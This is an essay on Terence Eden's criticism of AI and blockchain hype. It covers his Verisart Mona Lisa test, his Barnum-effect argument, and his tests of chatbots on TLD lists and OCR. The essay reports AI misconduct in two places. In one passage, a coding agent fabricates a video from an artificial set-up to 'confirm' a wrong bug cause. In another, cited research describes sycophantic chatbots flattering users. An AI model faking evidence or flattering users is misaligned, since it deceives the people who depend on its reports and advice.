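# Terence Eden's criticism of AI hype and technology marketing

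## Who Terence Eden is and how he tested a blockchain company's claims

Terence Eden is a British technologist who specialises in open standards, open-source software and privacy. On his blog, which goes back more than twenty years, he reviews books, reports security holes in other people's websites and critiques the claims that companies make for new products, many of them now AI products. He thinks AI can be useful, but he objects to hype, meaning claims that go beyond what anyone has shown a product to do. He was objecting to hype well before ChatGPT appeared, and in June 2018 he criticised a company that offered to protect the art market with a blockchain.

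Eden has worked in the industry and the government offices he writes about. He was a product manager at the mobile network O2 before he joined the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for government websites and software. In November 2018 GDS introduced him as its open standards lead in a podcast on emerging technology. Around the start of 2019 he moved to the Department of Health and Social Care, where, as he recalled in *Weeknotes* (2020), he helped to start NHSX, a unit for digital technology in the health service. In an earlier *Weeknotes* post he wrote that he left GDS because he had caught himself saying "We tried that a couple of years ago and it didn't work", and took it as a sign that he was getting blasé. Eden has since left the Civil Service but still writes about it. In May 2026 Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, cited his reading of a dispute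 over open source code in government.

He also had what he calls a "(brief) stint" teaching senior leaders about AI. In *What's an acceptable number of failures?* (2022), he wrote that he urged them above all to ask what failure rate they would accept. False positives, such as telling a healthy person that they have cancer, and false negatives, such as telling a sick person that they are well, both do harm. Always answering "no" eliminates false positives and always answering "yes" eliminates false negatives, so demanding zero errors of both kinds doesn't help. The buyer has to decide which errors to accept, and how many. Volume makes this harder. At one mistake in a thousand, a person who sorts ten emails a day makes a mistake about once in three months, while a filter that sorts a million a day makes a thousand a day. Eden was not arguing against AI. For jobs such as screening abusive posts,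 he described it as very fast, cheaper the more people use it and more reliable the more they correct it. A reader added that two models in a row can do better than one, with a quick filter that misses few cancers followed by a more reliable check, perhaps by a doctor, to remove the false alarms.

He also enjoys using AI tools. He hated art at school because he could not draw what he pictured, and in *Playing with Midjourney* (2023) he happily took up Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions into images. In *A whimsical fuzzy clock* (2023) he built a deliberately vague clock. One of the generated lines he shows with it is "Embrace the whimsy that dances upon moonlit beams."

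Most of his later criticism concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers train an LLM on a very large amount of text until it can continue a passage by repeatedly adding a likely next word or piece of a word. Eden's explanation for children is a game in which the players tell a story one word at a time, starting with "Once".

### A certificate for the Mona Lisa

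In 2018 the excitement was about blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep at once and whose past entries are very hard to change. The best-known one underlies the digital currency Bitcoin. The computers gather new entries into blocks, and each block contains a short code calculated from the block before it. Changing an old entry changes that code, so the next block no longer matches. A forger would have to rebuild every later block and get the rest of the network to accept the result. Nadel, in *Cryptocurrencies and the Art Market*, calls the ledger "append only" because nobody can erase a past entry. This design protects entries from tampering after they are recorded, but it doesn't ensure that they were true when someone typed them.

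Robert Norton and Bradford Schlei founded Verisart in 2015 to provide blockchain certificates of authenticity for physical art. By May 2018 the company had partnered with the auction house Paddle8, and a Verisart investor spoke of "an unprecedented level of transparency into the art market" in Artdaily's *Verisart and Paddle 8 announce the launch of the P8Pass* (2018).

Eden was in the audience when the company pitched at CogX, a technology conference, on 11 June. According to his *How I became Leonardo da Vinci on the Blockchain*, the pitch was about forgery and provenance, the documented history of who made a work and who has owned it. He rather liked the idea. The seller of a work signs its certificate with a private key, a secret number that only the seller holds, and lists the buyer's public key as the new owner's. Anyone can check the signature, and a public ledger records the whole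 chain of ownership.

Eden then tested the service by giving Verisart an email address and a photograph of the Mona Lisa from Wikipedia. The company did not ask for a public key, a certified copy of a passport or a high-resolution image of the painting. It issued a certificate naming him as the creator and put its verification on the Bitcoin blockchain. On Twitter, he remarked that dealers and auctioneers could now feel secure that he was the original artist, and added, as Bitcoinist (2018) reported, "I don't understand the blockchain hype."

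Eden acknowledged that nobody was going to give him the Mona Lisa. An article about Verisart on Obey Giant, the site of the street artist Shepard Fairey, who uses the service, includes the remark that fake Mona Lisas do the real one no harm. But everyone knows who painted the Mona Lisa, which makes it a good test even though it makes a poor fraud.

A commenter who ran a similar service raised a more awkward objection. He said the certificate carried Eden's own name, so it certified only a work by Terence Eden, which no collector wanted. To embarrass Verisart, Eden would have to register something as Damien Hirst, a living artist whose name sells. Eden answered that Verisart had not checked any name before publishing, so he could have claimed to be anyone. He inferred this from his one certificate and did not run a second test, but he was probably right. *Say hello to the new Verisart* (Jones,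 2022), a history on the company's own site, dates the introduction of identity verification to January 2021.

### What the ledger could not check

The test exposed missing checks at one company, but Eden also has broader objections. He argues first that no digital record can stay attached to a physical object, which would be a problem even if Verisart had examined his passport. A dealer can sell a fake with the genuine certificate and keep the original in a vault. Companies that promise to clean up global shipping have the same problem, because a QR code on a crate does not stop a middleman from swapping the contents.

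One commenter suggested putting an RFID tag, a small radio chip, in the picture frame. Eden asked what would stop him from moving the tag to another frame. The commenter agreed that nothing would, but said somebody might build a tag that shows tampering. Verisart already had a better answer for bronze sculptures. Artdaily's *Bronzechain* (2018) describes a scheme Verisart had launched that April with DACS, a British artists' rights society. The scheme pairs a hallmark stamped on the sculpture with a digital certificate from the artist and the foundry. A stamp in metal is much harder to move than a tag, but the scheme doesn't help with paintings on canvas.

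Eden also worries that false entries will be permanent in a ledger that nobody can edit. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, thought this missed the point of the product. He told his Twitter followers that Verisart is a tool for collecting and timestamping evidence, and that a claim to the Mona Lisa without evidence is obvious fraud. Since the ledger fixes the date of each entry, Eden could not have backdated his, and Bitcoinist quoted Todd calling that simple guarantee "a big improvement over the status quo". Todd has a point, because a claim to a Renaissance painting that first appears in June 2018 looks suspicious, and a reliable date is useful in a dispute about old paperwork. It helps less with new work, where a thief who registers a picture before the painter does gets the earlier date. Dated evidence also offers buyers much less than a certificate of authenticity, because they must still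 weigh the evidence themselves.

In the comments, the argument moved from permanence to money. One reader imagined people selling cars and land through smart contracts, blockchain programs that transfer the payment and the title together, with no notary to pay. Eden asked how a cheated buyer would get the money back. He said a judge can reverse a sale and a British credit-card company can refund one, but nobody can do either on an immutable ledger. Others replied that a refund is just a new transaction, and that victims of bank-transfer fraud in Europe rarely get their money back anyway. The refund argument fails when the seller refuses to pay, which is when the buyer needs help. The bank-fraud argument is stronger, and makes the gap between blockchain and conventional payments smaller than Eden allowed.

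Eden's broadest objection is that trust is a social problem that technology alone will not fix. He told one critic that the people who put data on a blockchain "can be hacked, fooled, or bribed". Several commenters agreed but rejected his conclusion. They said that Verisart's poor checks did not discredit the technology, and that people can verify what goes in. One proposed that experts inspect each work first and stake their reputations on the result. Another proposed a ledger shared by a collective of dealers, which anyone could read but only verified dealers could write to. Every member would run a copy. A dishonest dealer would then leave traces that competitors could see, and the records would survive if any dealer went bankrupt. The man who had mentioned Damien Hirst said his own service required artists to publish a Bitcoin address on their websites, so an impostor would also need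 control of Hirst's site.

These designs are sensible, and in all of them inspectors, dealers or whoever controls a website do the checking outside the blockchain. So Eden asked whether "a normal database" with public-key signatures would do the same job. He had argued in an earlier post that most uses of distributed ledgers were really a way to get people interested in cryptographic signing, and that many projects had no need to publish to an energy-inefficient global database. The commenter replied that a database could do it, but that such systems had failed to win organisations over and blockchain had succeeded, maybe because people did not really understand it. If that is right, the hype was useful because it helped persuade organisations to adopt a shared system. Rival firms that would never let one of them keep the records might agree to share a ledger, and that would be a real gain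 for as long as they kept sharing it, but it is no reason to think that a ledger can be used to distinguish true entries from false ones.

Someone from ArtChain.info, another art-certification service, dared Eden in the comments to try the same prank there and boasted of more than 370 registered works. Eden examined the site and published a post on its security flaws, including cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Elsewhere he defended centralised restaurant inspection against the idea of decentralised food safety reviews. He also complained about an event on blockchain and the future of society where speakers talked about investors and stakeholders but never users. His view of the technology hardened over time. He was sure in the Mona Lisa post that it had many sensible uses, but in a later post on the "Blokechain" he called the number of genuine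 uses "vanishingly small".

### What became of Verisart

The company did well enough after the episode. It won an award for the hottest blockchain app in July 2018, raised its first round of seed funding in 2019, and moved into NFTs (non-fungible tokens) in 2021. NFTs are unique blockchain entries that each stand for a particular item, often a digital picture.

Verisart also began to check people's identities. Its *What does certificate status mean?* now distinguishes a "Registered Record" from a Certificate of Authenticity. An unverified person can create a Registered Record, which confers no authenticity or ownership. To issue a Certificate of Authenticity, a person must prove their identity with government ID and have the creator's authorisation. A higher grade requires a secure identifier that links the object to the record. Older entries have changed too. One Verisart *Certificate of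 Authenticity* (2018), which another user created a week before Eden's test, now has the word "Unverified" by the issuer's name and a format update from January 2021, though the original entry remains in place.

With the new rules, Verisart in effect concedes that checks were missing. Eden's submission would presumably still earn a Registered Record today, and Verisart's *Protect your art* still offers ten unverified records a month on the free plan. Government ID establishes who is making a claim, but not whether that person painted the picture. A forger with valid ID could still apply, though only under a real name, which should deter some. The company's marketing still does not reflect these limits. Chow (2025), in *How we built a marketplace with provenance at its core*, announced a marketplace for certified works and promised that the certificates guarantee "100% authenticity".

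Verisart's *About us* lists 65,000 creators and collectors and 230,000 certificates for works with an estimated total value of $22 million. The average is less than $100 a certificate, far below the price of old masters. CorpSignals' *Verisart Limited*, a digest of company filings, lists an application to strike the British company off the register. A separate company, Verisart, Inc., publishes the app, so the filing doesn't necessarily mean that the service is closing.

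Blockchain art in general has gone through a hype cycle, in which a new technology attracts inflated expectations, disappoints, and then finds a more modest use or disappears. The artist duo LoVid told The Art Newspaper (2026) that people were enthusiastic about all sorts of NFTs in 2021 and 2022, but that marketplaces and platforms, with very few exceptions, do not work for them. They now sell NFTs privately, through galleries or from the studio, and have begun to include them with paintings and photographs as certificates of authenticity. This practice is close to Verisart's original idea, except that the buyer deals with the artists or their gallery.

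Eden needed only an email address and a picture that anyone can download to test Verisart. He later tested AI products the same way, by trying the seller's central promise on a small task whose result he could judge himself. When ChatGPT was new, he asked it for a limerick about a man from Woking. One false certificate was enough to show that Verisart did not check its users' claims, but a single bad answer reveals less about a chatbot, which might get the next ninety-nine right. Eden used to ask senior leaders how many failures they would accept, and judging a chatbot by that standard requires counting its errors over many attempts.

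## Why he thinks AI seems more intelligent than it is

Eden has offered two explanations for why chatbots impress people. In 2023 he argued that chatbots produce vague statements and that readers supply the meaning. In 2025 he argued that chatbots are most convincing to people who cannot check the answers.

### What he means by "AI" and "intelligence"

In *Artificial Intelligence is a Horseless Carriage* (2018), written five years before he wrote about chatbots, Eden compared the term "artificial intelligence" to "horseless carriage", an early name for the car. Such names sell a new technology by comparing it with something familiar. He thought "artificial intelligence" gave laypeople a rough idea of where the technology was going but hid the interesting details. For most purposes he takes AI to mean "complicated algorithms running on very fast computers", which would cover a weather forecast.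 He ended with a joke definition that treats the intelligence as something the observer perceives. Drawing on the origins of words such as "calculus" (a counting stone), it describes a magician who moves stones so that a casual observer thinks they are moving themselves.

The linguist Emily Bender makes a similar complaint. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she traces the term to a grant proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues, who needed a label that would tie together diverse problems and appeal to a funder. Programs that predict protein shapes, match photographs of faces and generate text still share the label, and Bender argues that this makes them sound like one technology that can do everything. Eden dislikes the same sales pitch, but he sometimes groups different technologies together himself. In *Large Language Models and Pareidolia* (2025), he goes from a photo program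 that offered a painted portrait for tagging to a Google answer that miscounted a letter, as though the two errors had the same cause.

His accounts of how LLMs work vary in quality. In *LLMs are good for coding because your documentation is shit* (2024), he wrote that they process text using the known rules of English, but nobody programs those rules into an LLM. *Demonstrating a LLM using children* (2023) explains them better, through a children's game. After "Once upon a time", one player might add "there" and another "dragons", and the choice affects everything that follows. Eden asks players which early words dominate the story, and where it goes if everyone has just watched a lot of Disney princess films. These questions are a good introduction to how an LLM's output depends on the text so far and on its training data. He admits that, unlike ChatGPT, the game has several players, who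 have read different books and may try to derail the story.

The game shows how an LLM produces text, but little about how much a program must learn to choose the next word well. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that calling LLMs "just" autocomplete implies that they only memorise, when there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, gives an example using the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. He trained a language model to continue sentences in a 17-symbol language he had invented. Each sentence lists the starting board and then each tile to move, with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. Any program that can reliably continue these sentences for new boards is solving the puzzle, even though it only predicts the next word.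 Bhatia was mainly interested in why such models still blunder, which is closer to Eden's experience.

Eden doesn't define intelligence but compares products with people, such as an intern, a "moderately intelligent teenager" or, after Gemini garbled a newspaper clipping, a six-year-old. In the pareidolia post he imagines a brilliant graduate who, asked for white tea, whitens it with correction fluid. Such comparisons are fair when a company sells its product as a substitute for a junior employee. They are a poor measure of general ability because they assume that anyone who fails at a simple task can't be trusted with a harder one. That holds for people, but a program that made the graduate's mistake might still do a company's accounts well. Willison has warned against assuming that failures which would discredit a human should discredit a machine in the same way. In 2024 he quoted Ethan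 Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI and thought the best models were probably better than any intern "but also weirder". Mollick preferred to imagine a patient new colleague who forgets everything between conversations.

### The Barnum effect

Eden published *How much of AI's recent success is due to the Forer Effect?* in February 2023, soon after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The journalist Martin Bryant had posted the chatbot's opinion of him. The first paragraph described Bryant as an influential figure in technology and media who cared about consumer rights and had tweeted about aliens invading Earth. Eden thought this was a reasonably good summary. In the second paragraph, the chatbot said it respected Bryant but added that he sometimes made unfair generalisations and could be more open-minded. That description fits almost anyone, and Eden asked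 his readers to reread it as if it were about them.

Psychologists call the tendency to accept such statements as personal the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum, or the Forer effect, after Bertram Forer, who demonstrated it on his students in 1948. Forer gave 39 students a personality test. A week later he gave each of them a sketch supposedly based on their answers and asked them to rate its accuracy from 0 to 5. The average rating was about 4.3. Every student had received the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. Eden's favourite statement of this kind is "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic."

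Eden generalised from Bryant's second paragraph to all LLMs. He wrote that their "genius" lies in stringing together meaningless sentences that human brains give meaning to. Reading ChatGPT sometimes felt to him like a cold reading, in which a supposed psychic makes likely guesses and the client reads meaning into them. He added that investors are even more prone to see what they want to see, because they have put millions into the technology.

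The argument gets weaker as it goes on. Bryant's second paragraph is a good example of a Barnum statement, but the first is not, since few people have tweeted about an alien invasion. Barnum statements also have meaning, and they work because they are true of nearly everyone. Eden says that they make up quite a lot of ChatGPT's output, but he did not count them. Wishful thinking can mislead the investors even without Barnum statements, and they also have money to lose if they are wrong. Researchers could adapt Forer's method to test this by showing people two unlabelled chatbot descriptions, one of themselves and one of a stranger, and asking which is theirs. If the chatbot offers only Barnum statements, people will do little better than chance.

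The philosopher Luciano Floridi has a broader term, "semantic pareidolia", for what Eden describes. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Pareidolia* explains it as people's tendency to see consciousness in simulated conversation, much as they see faces in clouds. Eden instead uses "pareidolia" for the tendency of LLMs to treat well-formed rubbish as good text.

Eden later updated the Forer post to say that talking to AI may be even more like talking to a psychic than he had realised. The update almost certainly links to *The LLMentalist Effect*, an essay that Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, published that July. Bjarnason had called the connection "obvious in hindsight" when Eden's post came out, and in the essay he credits Eden with reminding him of psychics. He adds that the audience selects itself, because sceptics try a chatbot and leave, while believers keep talking to it and finding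 confirmation. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Bjarnason argues that raters with little time or expertise will tend to reward whatever sounds accurate. He thinks this has accidentally turned chatbots into mechanical psychics.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of LLMs, praised the essay in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?* A later blog post, *A psychic's con* (2025), objects that Bjarnason's title primes readers to be sceptical and that some of his early statements close off lines of enquiry. This criticism is fair, because Bjarnason allows only two possibilities, that the industry has stumbled on a new kind of mind or that the intelligence is an illusion in the user's mind. A program might also solve problems without being a mind.

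The Barnum effect cannot explain a correct proof or a working program, because whether a proof checks or a program runs doesn't depend on the user's opinion of it. Bjarnason's point about training is also out of date. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, notes that LLMs now spend much of their training on tasks that are graded automatically, for instance by running the code they have written, and a confident tone does not improve those grades. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave LLMs sentences in which nonsense strings had replaced most of the content words. A model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". This reverses Eden's account, because the model found meaning in text that looks like nonsense to a human reader.

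His argument works much better for praise and personal advice, where there is often nothing to check. 18Forty, a Jewish media organisation that calls AI "this generation's psychic-in-a-box", quotes an intern who expected to waste half an hour with a chatbot but ended up considering her doubts and fears. She attributed this partly to its supportive phrases. Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of such support in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), using two experiments with 1,604 people on personal conflicts. Participants who got answers that took their side became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the chatbot more. Eden came close to this finding when he wrote in *LLMs are still surprisingly bad at some simple tasks* (2025) that AI "tells people what they want to hear".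 He called that the Barnum effect, which relies on vague statements, but a chatbot can also flatter someone by praising a specific business plan in detail and still be wrong about it.

### Why people disagree about AI

In June 2025 Eden asked why people have such different experiences with AI. He had told a friend in a fairly senior job on Google's Gemini that the AI summaries in Google's search results were wrong every time he saw one. The friend found them helpful and used them constantly to look up technical terms and hardware specifications. Eden sent screenshots of mistakes, and the friend replied that his side was seeing the opposite. Eden suggested that the more he knows about a subject, the less competent the AI seems. People who don't understand what they're asking for can't judge the answer. He left open whether users also differ in some deeper way, but by September he was more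 definite. He compared AI to a medical drama, whose dialogue sounds good to him but probably makes real doctors cringe.

Eden connects this with Gell-Mann amnesia, which the novelist Michael Crichton named after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. A newspaper reader notices that an article on their own subject is full of errors, then trusts the next article, on a subject they don't know. Eden wrote that AI needs a new term, and he was right, because amnesia requires having noticed the errors, and many of the people he has in mind never do. One of his readers described a friend who began to doubt a lawyer's advice after ChatGPT gave a different answer to the same question. The reader told the friend to try the chatbot on a subject the friend knew well. That is good advice, though it only helps someone who remembers the result when they next ask about law.

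Knowing a subject well doesn't always make people less impressed by AI's work in it. Many programmers think highly of AI for programming. One told Eden that ChatGPT had been phenomenal at refactoring his code (reorganising it without changing what it does), although he had to correct its mistakes. When Eden asked how he knew which mistakes he hadn't caught, the programmer said he tested the code, as he would test a person's.

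Luu describes a more extreme case in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. He asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. Its first answer was outside the range of dates he had given, and the next one or two were also plainly wrong. It then named a plausible change and produced a video that seemed to confirm it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that the video came from an artificial set-up built to fake the result. The next answer was correct. Luu says anyone would fire a person who behaved like this, but he still considered the exercise a huge time saver and began to use agents much more.

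Luu caught the errors because he knew the subject, as Eden would expect, but they did not put him off. Testing each answer took him less effort than searching for the bug himself. With the newspaper clipping, Eden thought he had probably spent more time correcting the text than the AI had saved him. The effort of checking, compared with that of doing the work, explains both reactions better than expertise alone does.

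The tools have also changed since Eden wrote. Willison (2026) says in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that coding agents often made mistakes until two models released in November 2025 made them reliable enough for daily use. But experts can misjudge how well these tools work. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial is too old to be good evidence about current tools, but it is a reason to ask for measurements even when an expert praises AI.

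LLMs' competence also varies with the task. Goedecke, an experienced software engineer, finds that they handle normal programs well but are terrible at designing software that itself uses LLMs. He can judge both kinds of work, so the difference probably doesn't come from gaps in his own expertise. He also describes someone whose agent spent weeks on an elaborate logical system for spotting contradictions between notes, when it could have used an LLM to look for them. That user did not know enough to stop it sooner, which is the situation Eden warns about.

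Axios' *The three realities of AI* offers the rival explanation that doubters judge AI by glitchy chatbots and viral failures, while power users run agents around the clock. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, complained that many people form their view from one session with the free version of ChatGPT. Axios also cites a report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. But Anthropic has a product to sell, and people who succeed early are more likely to become experienced users. Still, the choice of model clearly matters. One reader blamed Eden's bad results on the cheap model behind Google's search summaries. The model can't explain Eden's argument with his friend, since both men were judging the same summaries. They may have asked different questions, or one of them may have checked more carefully.

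A Google employee and a veteran critic of hype may also come to the same search page with different expectations. Snyder's *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* reports on MIT Media Lab research into the effect of such expectations. In a 2023 experiment there, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 310 people different descriptions of the same chatbot before they talked to it about mental health. Of those told that it was caring, 88% came to agree, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The people told it was caring also found it more trustworthy and effective.

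In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people what mental states an LLM could have, then let them revise their answers to a task after seeing an LLM's advice. People who credited the LLM with more intelligence were much more likely to take the advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were, if anything, less likely to. This is a correlation, and some participants may have thought LLMs were intelligent because LLMs had given them good advice before.

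## What his tests of AI products found

ChatGPT did badly with the limerick about the man from Woking. The first, second and fifth lines of a limerick should rhyme, but ChatGPT ended them with "Woking", "uneventful" and "adventurous". It did rhyme the third and fourth lines, with "bank" and "tank". It also added a note explaining that Woking is a town in Surrey. An older post by Eden about Google's attempts to read restaurant menus shows a chicken tikka masala at £1,990, presumably because Google missed the decimal point in £19.90.

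Mistakes like that matter more now that companies are promising agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. In a recent post, Eden gives the example of asking an agent to find a restaurant for a date that evening, and notes that forecasters were already promising such helpers in the 1990s. An agent that relied on the £1,990 price for the curry would presumably reject that restaurant.

The test he has repeated most is a question about two lists. He put it to chatbots in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

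### Two lists of names

A top-level domain (TLD) is the last part of an internet address, such as .com, .de for Germany or the .mobi of Eden's own site. An HTML element is a named building block of a web page, such as video, which places a video on the page, or li, which marks an item in a list. The two sets of names are unrelated, but some names appear in both. For example, br is both the element that starts a new line and the TLD for Brazil. In *False Friends*, a post from September 2023, Eden compared these shared names to words that look alike in two languages but mean different things, such as "gift", which means "poison" in German.

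Eden asked, "Which TLDs have the same name as valid HTML5 elements?" ChatGPT offered .dev and .app. Both are real TLDs, but HTML has no element called dev or app. Eden then went through the official lists himself and found fifteen matches: audio, br, data, hr, li, link, map, menu, search, select, style, td, th, tr and video. He listed two more, center and tt, separately because they are no longer valid HTML.

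In September 2025 Eden asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same question, but he didn't say which model versions he used. Two readers then tried to get better answers, one by using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other by splitting the job into three steps. The table shows how the answers scored against his fifteen.

| Answer | Right | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
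| Claude, 2025 (main list) | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| A reader's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| A reader's three-step prompt, 2025 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The answer Gemini gave Eden is missing from the table because he left out about a dozen of its items when he quoted it. Most of the items he quoted, such as .article and .body, were names of HTML elements with a dot in front.

When Eden taught senior leaders about AI, he told them to decide which kind of error they could tolerate, and that choice matters here too. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most matches, but a fifth of its list was false. Claude listed nothing false but left out more than half of the matches. Someone trying to register a matching address would soon discover that a false entry such as .nav is not for sale. Omissions are harder to catch, because someone who needed the complete list would have no reason to suspect that Claude's seven matches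 were not all of them. Every answer in the table omits search, but this is excusable because HTML gained that element only in 2023, and HTML5 in the strict sense is the 2014 edition.

Eden also made mistakes when he marked the answers. He wrote that Claude had ignored "a dozen more" matches, but only eight remain on his list. He corrected ChatGPT's false .code but overlooked .nav, which was also false. He said that Gemini's list had no overlap with TLDs, although it included .audio. When the reader posted the Gemini 2.5 Pro answer, Eden spotted two of its four omissions and one of its three false matches. Some of these mistakes make the chatbots look better and others don't, so bias doesn't explain them well. People are bad at the tedious work of comparing lists by eye, as Eden partly acknowledged when he mentioned his "tired human eyes". His verdict still holds after these corrections, since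 no chatbot gave all fifteen matches.

### The objections

Eden expected readers to say his prompt was bad, and answered them in the first comment. He thought the question was unambiguous and had a factual answer that anyone could check. He also wondered whether finding the right prompt would take longer than doing the job by hand.

One reader told Eden he was prompting the model wrong and used a three-step prompt instead, asking for two lists separately and then explaining how to build a third from them. At first the model gave a link or replied that the list was too long instead of printing all the TLDs, and the reader had to insist. The result was much better than anything Eden got, but the reader announced that it had worked when a third of the matches were missing. I think this supports Eden better than the chatbots' own mistakes do, because the reader was motivated and arguing about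 accuracy, yet still accepted an incomplete answer because it looked finished.

 

The objection about the model is stronger. Gemini 2.5 Pro found eleven matches, while the sample Eden quoted from Gemini contained one. Eden's reply, which listed some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, was fair, but the two products' results differ so much that a verdict on "Gemini" means little without the version.

Other readers thought he had chosen the wrong kind of task. One said LLMs are bad at working methodically through more than a few dozen items. Another suggested asking only about things many people have written about, and gave three recent successes: how to keep a charger from falling out of an aeroplane socket, how sports odds work, and how Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore are related. Eden answered that his result had been on his blog for two years and that both source lists were well documented.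 The reader replied that one blog is not good documentation and that nobody should want an LLM to treat it as such.

The readers explain the failure better. A chatbot that answers from its training data has processed a lot of text about TLDs and HTML, but it produces likely next words rather than checking each of more than a thousand TLDs, as a few lines of code would. Eden has the stronger argument about the product, because the answers included no warning that the question was unsuitable. ChatGPT began by promising to check carefully, then listed its false matches under the heading "Confirmed Matches".

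One try per product is a small sample, but it still gives some evidence. If each of the three chatbots normally got this question right nine times in ten, all three would fail about once in a thousand tries, assuming their errors are independent. So ordinary users in September 2025 probably often got wrong answers to it. The test did not measure how the best available system would have done with access to both lists and a way to run code.

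### The newspaper clipping

Three months earlier Eden had tried optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into editable, searchable text. The friend who worked on Gemini had encouraged him to try it. Eden gave Gemini a scan of an old newspaper story about Halloween at an infants' school.

Gemini's version read smoothly. It described the children as "engaged in trying out all sorts of imaginations", but a reader's phone later transcribed the phrase as "enjoying stretching their imaginations". Further down, a six-year-old had made a paper witch, but in ChatGPT's version she promised to be "a scary little witch". Eden said that both programs had made things up, and he counted about half a dozen mistakes in Gemini's 300 words. An invented sentence is worse than a misspelling because nothing about it looks wrong.

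Tesseract, an open-source OCR program much older than today's chatbots, did far better on the same clipping. Eden conceded that it might mistake a speck of dust for a comma, but said it had never made up a sentence when he used it. A commenter had noticed the same difference in text-to-speech software, where Google's newer generative voices were more expressive than the old ones but sometimes said something completely different from the script.

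One reader then ran the clipping through Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and all three transcribed it perfectly on the first attempt. Another gave both of the post's images to Gemini, which also made no errors. A third had seen Microsoft's Copilot transcribe a handwritten court ledger from the late 1600s and translate it from Latin very well, but didn't know whether it would do so reliably.

Simon Willison, who had spent a year experimenting with LLMs for this purpose, was surprised by Eden's results and asked how large the image was and which exact model he had used. Willison's own worst result had come from a very long image, which the service had shrunk until the text was illegible. The model had then invented the contents. Eden replied that the full scan was about 2,400 pixels wide, with six columns of text, but did not say which model he had used.

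That works out at roughly 400 pixels a column, which is legible unless the image is shrunk. At least some of the readers were using the short excerpts from the post, so they may have unknowingly run an easier test. Nobody confirmed this, and a difference between model versions would also explain the results. Willison also said that he had trusted even the top models with documents this complex for only about four months. Eden's complaint about the product stands either way, because if Gemini could not read the scan, an ordinary user needed a warning but got fluent false text instead.

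### The same question a year later

Eden's favourite reply to his 2025 test was that AI would be better next year. So a year later he repeated the test and published the results in *Are LLMs still surprisingly bad at some simple tasks?* (2026).

Gemini's default model, Flash, opened its list with .a, which cannot exist because a TLD needs at least two characters. Eden quotes five of its matches, and only .audio is right. Gemini's extended thinking mode, which spends longer on a question before answering, made up no matches, but it missed .data, .map, .search and .select. That would give it eleven of the fifteen, the same score as the reader's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. A friend's Claude missed .search, .select and every country code, which leaves seven. Eden rightly rejected the excuse that country codes fall outside the question, since they are TLDs. Perplexity, an AI search engine, returned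 54 matches, most of them wrong.

Two answers were right. One came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a very high effort setting, which appeared to find every element and identified two as obsolete. The other came from Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which astonished Eden until he saw that it had copied the list from his own 2023 post. A correct answer with a link to its source is useful to the user, but nearly worthless as a test of ability. The question is also becoming less useful as a test, because any product that searches the web can now find the answer and would repeat a mistake in it just as readily.

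Eden was too harsh on one answer. Another friend's Claude model gave matches that looked accurate and then listed some near misses that nobody had asked for, including .forum, .market, .navy, .press, .dell and .baseball. Eden could not see why they were included and called them verbiage "designed to trick the user". But they were real near misses, because each of these TLDs is the name of an HTML element (form, mark, nav, pre, del and base) with letters added.

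He also revealed that some TLDs are valid names for custom elements, which web developers can create themselves. These names must start with a lower-case letter, contain a dash and contain no capitals. TLDs in scripts such as Hindi's have a second spelling in plain Latin characters, beginning "xn--", and more than 150 of these spellings meet the rules. This makes a good puzzle but a bad marking scheme, because the two answers he had just called correct would be wrong, as would his own list from 2023. It is also hard to reconcile with his assurance in 2025 that the question was not ambiguous.

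The people who told him to wait a year seem to have been partly right. No chatbot he tried in 2025 found all fifteen, but in 2026 at least one did, without copying from him as far as he could tell. The default products were still poor. Eden asked how a user is supposed to know which model to choose, and how anyone can be confident it will be right every time.

### How often the best models fail at easy things

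Researchers at Google have since tried to measure this. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with social media posts in which people showed off the elementary mistakes of new models. They grouped such mistakes by skill and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

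The finished test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. On a single attempt, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success over repeated attempts and across the variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Small error rates add up, so a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent attempts in a row right only about 89% of the time. Weaker models fell much further, one of them to 18.6%.

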